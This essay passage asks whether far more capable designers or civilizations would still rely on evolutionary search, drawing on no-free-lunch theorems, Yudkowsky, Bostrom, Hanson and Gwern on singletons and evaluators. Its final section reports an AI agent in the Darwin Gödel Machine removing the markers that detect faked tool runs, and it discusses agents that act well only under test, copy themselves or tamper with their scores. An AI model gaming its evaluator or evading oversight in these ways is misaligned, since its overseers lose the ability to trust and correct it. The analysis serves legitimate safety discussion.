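People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no designer could do without trial and error. David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorems in 1997, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The theorems cover a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, with each assignment equally likely. Averaged over these assignments, any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally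 well after the same number of tests.

To see why, suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible score tables. A search that tests A and then B finds a 1 in six of the eight and fails only in the two where A and B both score 0. A search that tests A first, then B if A scores 1 or C if A scores 0, also finds a 1 in six. Under these conditions, the score of one design carries no information about the others, so no rule for choosing the next test can help.

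The result applies to evolutionary search too. Averaged over all possible problems, a search that bred from the worst candidates would do as well as one that bred from the best, provided neither repeated a test. Evolutionary search does better only if good candidates tend to resemble other good candidates. A designer who knows more about the problem can often use a better-suited method. Cziko notes, for example, that simple hill climbing or calculus is enough to find how much fertilizer gives the highest yield.

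The theorems also have little bearing on real design problems, because they give equal weight to every score table. For 20-bit strings that score 0 or 1, the number of possible tables has more than 315,000 digits, and in almost all of them the scores follow no pattern. Engineers work on problems with patterns, such as thicker beams making a bridge stronger. The theorems rule out a method that is best for every problem, but they allow for a designer that understands the problems it faces well enough to need very little search.

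### Yudkowsky on evolution and intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that intelligence is a far stronger designer than natural selection. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), he uses two approximations from population genetics. A mutation that gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With a 3% advantage and 100,000 animals, the chance is about 6% and the spread takes about 768 generations.

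Mutations that depend on each other are much less likely to spread. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have mutation A, and one animal in a hundred has A. B's average advantage is then 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. So A usually has to become common before B can spread. Yudkowsky points out that a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

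These calculations don't apply directly to evolution controlled by a designer. Genes spread only through their carriers' offspring, while a designer can copy a good candidate immediately or use strong selection. By his formula, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 460 generations to spread through a population of 1,000. In the earlier example, an exploit took over nearly all of a population that size in 12 generations.

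The difficulty with interdependent parts applies more widely, and language models have partly overcome it. Replying to readers, Yudkowsky granted that genetic algorithms can compete with people at tasks like writing 37 lines of code with a clear test of success, but said they fail badly at anything larger. AlphaEvolve evolves files of several hundred lines, but a language model makes the edits. This fits his view of random mutation, and it suggests that much of what an "evolutionary" system achieves now comes from intelligence.

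Some readers objected that the method's usefulness depends on how much time and compute each test takes. One argued that 768 rounds for a 3% improvement could be worthwhile if each round took little enough of both. At one second per round, they would take about 13 minutes. Another reader thought the method could be useful when engineers were struggling to find even a 1% improvement. Developers now use evolutionary search in much this way, on well-measured systems that people have already improved a great deal.

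Yudkowsky also argues in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that an AI able to rewrite itself completely could redesign its own way of searching, and might find something better than any method people know. Natural selection, by contrast, has produced ever more complex animals while its own workings have changed only a few times, for instance with the arrival of sex, and people have improved science and technology without redesigning their brains. The possibility that an AI could find a better method is a good reason not to assume that today's methods will last. But the AI would still need a way to tell whether a change to itself was an improvement, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes.

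Others doubt that guided searches should count as Darwinian. *The Selfish Machine* treats this as a matter of degree, with evolution becoming less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky objects to calling both natural selection and processes driven by intelligence "evolutionary." AlphaEvolve still meets the narrower definition used here, but the objection weakens the inference from present use. If the language model accounts for most of the system's success, that success is weaker evidence about whether a better designer would need the rest of the loop.

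### Reasons that might not last

Developers use evolutionary search for several different reasons, and greater capability would affect them differently.

| Reason for using it now | Example | Would a much better designer still have this reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are unavailable or need too much memory | Evolution strategies, which mostly estimate a gradient | Only where the hardware or the reward imposes that limit |
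| Nobody can predict how the parts will interact | Arranging the layers of Nemotron-Flash | Less often, as theory improves |
| Cheap tests can find small gains | Circle packing and GPU kernels | Yes, if the gains are worth more than the tests |
| Success depends on what other agents do | AlphaStar's training league, a borderline case | Yes, if the other agents are about as capable |

Immature theory explains much of the second row. DASH, for example, replaced many trials with gradient descent. Habit probably also plays a part. Simple baselines matched ShinkaEvolve on many problems, so some developers may be maintaining populations they don't need.

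Cheap computing may be a more lasting reason to use evolutionary search, because reasoning also uses computing power. If working out the best setting takes an hour and a thousand blind trials take a minute on the same machine, even a superintelligence would run the trials. That would change only if reasoning came to use less computing power than testing. So far, stronger models have tended to need fewer candidates, but also to write programs that run huge numbers of random trials.

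Far more capable designers would probably still have reason to test designs and build on those that work, at least for problems at the limit of their ability. The case for large populations, crossover and elaborate archives is weaker, since simpler methods already do about as well on many tasks. Such designers would therefore likely use evolutionary search somewhere, if only as a small routine inside a program, but it is much less certain that they would depend on it for anything important.

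The loss from giving up evolutionary search would also vary. In Oved and colleagues' comparison at equal token budgets, evolution was usually at most 5% better than independent sampling, but in one GPU-kernel experiment, building on earlier solutions made the resulting kernel 2.6 times as fast. A civilization with a good reason to give up evolutionary search might accept a loss of a few percent, but would find it harder to give up a factor of 2.6 across its whole economy.

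### From a tool to a civilization

The final step of the argument uses "evolution" in two senses. The evidence from AI laboratories concerns designer-controlled evolution, in which candidates do not own resources, copy themselves or choose the evaluator. A packing program that scores well gains no power over the next round. A civilization worried about competition among its members wants to prevent uncontrolled evolution, and it could do that while still running as many searches over packing programs as it liked.

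In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that competition could go on producing complex and intelligent forms of organization while gradually eliminating the kinds of being that people care about. In some circumstances, he argues, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. A singleton could carry out such a policy. In *What is a Singleton?*, he writes that it could be a world republic, a machine that enforces a few background rules almost unnoticed, or a moral code that every agent follows and helps to enforce, so it need not be a single mind or a strict central government.

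Living bodies show that a system can suppress selection among its parts in general while using it for particular jobs. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, notes that trillions of cells cooperate for a lifetime and only a few ever turn into cancers. Yet the body uses selection to fight infections, making many different antibodies and multiplying the cells whose antibodies bind best. *The Future of Darwinism* gives the competition of neurons for connections as another possible case. Selection among antibody-producing cells carries a risk, since many human lymphomas start in cells that were mutating and multiplying to improve their antibodies.

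### What no evaluator asks for

A contained search improves only what its evaluator can score. Open competition can reward things that nobody thought to ask for, so a civilization that allowed only contained searches might miss them.

The economist Robin Hanson has written the most about the possible harms of central control. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he argues that competition and selection best explain the broad trends of history, and that hopeful visions of the future are wrongly based on the assumption that planning will replace them. *Will World Government Rot?* collects evidence that innovation falls sharply when a very small number of firms dominate an industry. Hanson also blames strong regulation for raising the cost of nuclear power and limiting its use. A civilization with one set of official goals might stagnate for similar reasons.

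However, much of this benefit does not require uncontrolled evolution. Hanson himself notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that governments often use competition internally at smaller scales. A singleton could let its members start companies, publish rival theories and live in very different societies, while forbidding the winners from copying themselves without limit or seizing the losers' resources. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain such diversity.

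The record of human firms supports this possibility. Gwern points out that companies vary and bad ones go bankrupt, but companies cannot reproduce. A successful company that sets up a new one often fails to pass on what made it successful, so the descendants of the best-run companies do not take over every industry. Markets have therefore been productive without much cumulative selection among firms. Markets need many independent people deciding what to make and buy, which a singleton could allow.

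A singleton would still lose something if its rules excluded whole ways of life before anyone knew their value. One with varied members and many independent evaluators would lose less than one with a single measure of success. So this reply is a good argument against a uniform civilization, but a weak one against a civilization that only stops its members from multiplying without restraint.

### Who selects the evaluators

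A harder objection to answer is that nothing outside a singleton tests its choice of evaluators. AlphaEvolve's users noticed exploits because they could check a score against something else, such as a known mathematical result. A civilization that judged all its projects by the wrong standard might have nothing to check that standard against.

Gwern describes the general problem as two nested loops. The inner loop plans quickly and learns from little data, but may pursue the wrong goal. The outer loop is slow and wasteful, but it acts on real outcomes, such as death or bankruptcy, so it eventually removes planners that have gone badly wrong. Bostrom similarly argues that a stagnating state may lose a war, lose its people to emigration or copy a more successful neighbor, but that none of this could correct a bad singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

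Hanson's *Beware Competent World Govt* considers a government that is very good at pursuing a bad goal. Hanson invented futarchy, a proposed system in which people choose measures of success and betting markets estimate which policies would raise them. He warns that a world government using futarchy to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping residents happy might suppress every rival while its comfortable population shrank toward extinction. The markets' estimates could be accurate throughout, because the mistake would be in the choice of measure. An evolutionary search with a flawed evaluator has the same problem, and a more competent search makes it worse.

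Hanson also expects complex systems of control to "rot," as large software systems and legal codes do when their parts become too entangled to change. The comparison is suggestive but far from conclusive. His evidence on firms is mixed: older firms grow more slowly but do not seem to die at a higher rate. People can also rewrite software from scratch, and the emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified and reorganized. Hanson leaves open whether a world government would decay or renew itself, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

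The outer loop is also a poor designer. Gwern compares it to running a business in which the only feedback is whether the company went bankrupt, which is one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions. Large cultures rarely die out and often last for millennia, so selection has very little chance to improve their customs. Competition among a few civilizations would provide even less information. It might remove some that were heading for ruin, but would hardly find good values for the rest.

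Competition also does not select for good values. Hanson calls a society adaptive in the biological sense, meaning that it survives and spreads. A civilization that grows more slowly to protect what it cares about fails that test without making a mistake by its own standards. Unrestricted competition could replace it with the kind of agents that Bostrom fears. A singleton therefore loses some insurance against ruin by avoiding competition, but competition would not have reliably corrected its goals.

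The singleton could replace part of that insurance by keeping several independent societies, letting each challenge the common evaluators, and checking long-term results that no single office controls. These arrangements would help only if the singleton got them roughly right at the start and did not later abolish them. The loss of that insurance is the most serious drawback of central control raised in the three replies considered here, but uncontrolled evolution would be a dangerous remedy.

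Hanson adds that a government able to manage competition would probably prevent interstellar colonization, because distant colonies could escape its control. Bostrom instead sees preventing a colonization race as an advantage, since such a race might use up the resources of space, a prediction he takes from one of Hanson's own models. They agree that a singleton could restrain expansion, but what would be lost depends partly on whether it could expand in some other way. Bostrom allows for a singleton united only by its members' shared fundamental goals. If AI minds could copy those goals without error, distant colonies might remain part of the singleton without constant supervision, but nobody knows whether the goals would stay fixed through long periods of learning and self-modification.

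### Candidates that act outside the search

Containment is easiest when the candidates are not agents. A rule for packing boxes or a list of layer types can do something only when the search runs it. A search over agents may produce candidates that can write code, use a network and recognize how the evaluator works. The designer then has to enforce the three features that keep evolution under the designer's control, because a capable agent might acquire resources, copy itself to another machine or interfere with its own score.

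Existing systems have shown only a limited version of this. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed the markers that its evaluator used to detect faked tool runs, which affected its score but did not take the agent outside the experiment. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently under test without understanding the test. An agent that understood it could do the same on purpose.

*The Selfish Machine* compares the selection of AI systems to the domestication of animals. Breeders can favor docile and obedient animals, so selection by people need not produce the selfish drives that natural selection often does. This holds as long as breeders can recognize docility. If they can observe behavior only during tests, selection will also favor agents that behave well only when tested.

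A very capable civilization might contain its searches much better than people can, but it would probably also be searching over more capable agents. It could avoid much of the danger by limiting evolutionary search to programs and designs that cannot act on their own. When it needed new agents, it could design them directly, copy ones whose behavior it knew well, or accept only changes it could verify. It would give up some of the possible gains from breeding agents but keep most of the uses that laboratories have found for evolutionary search so far.
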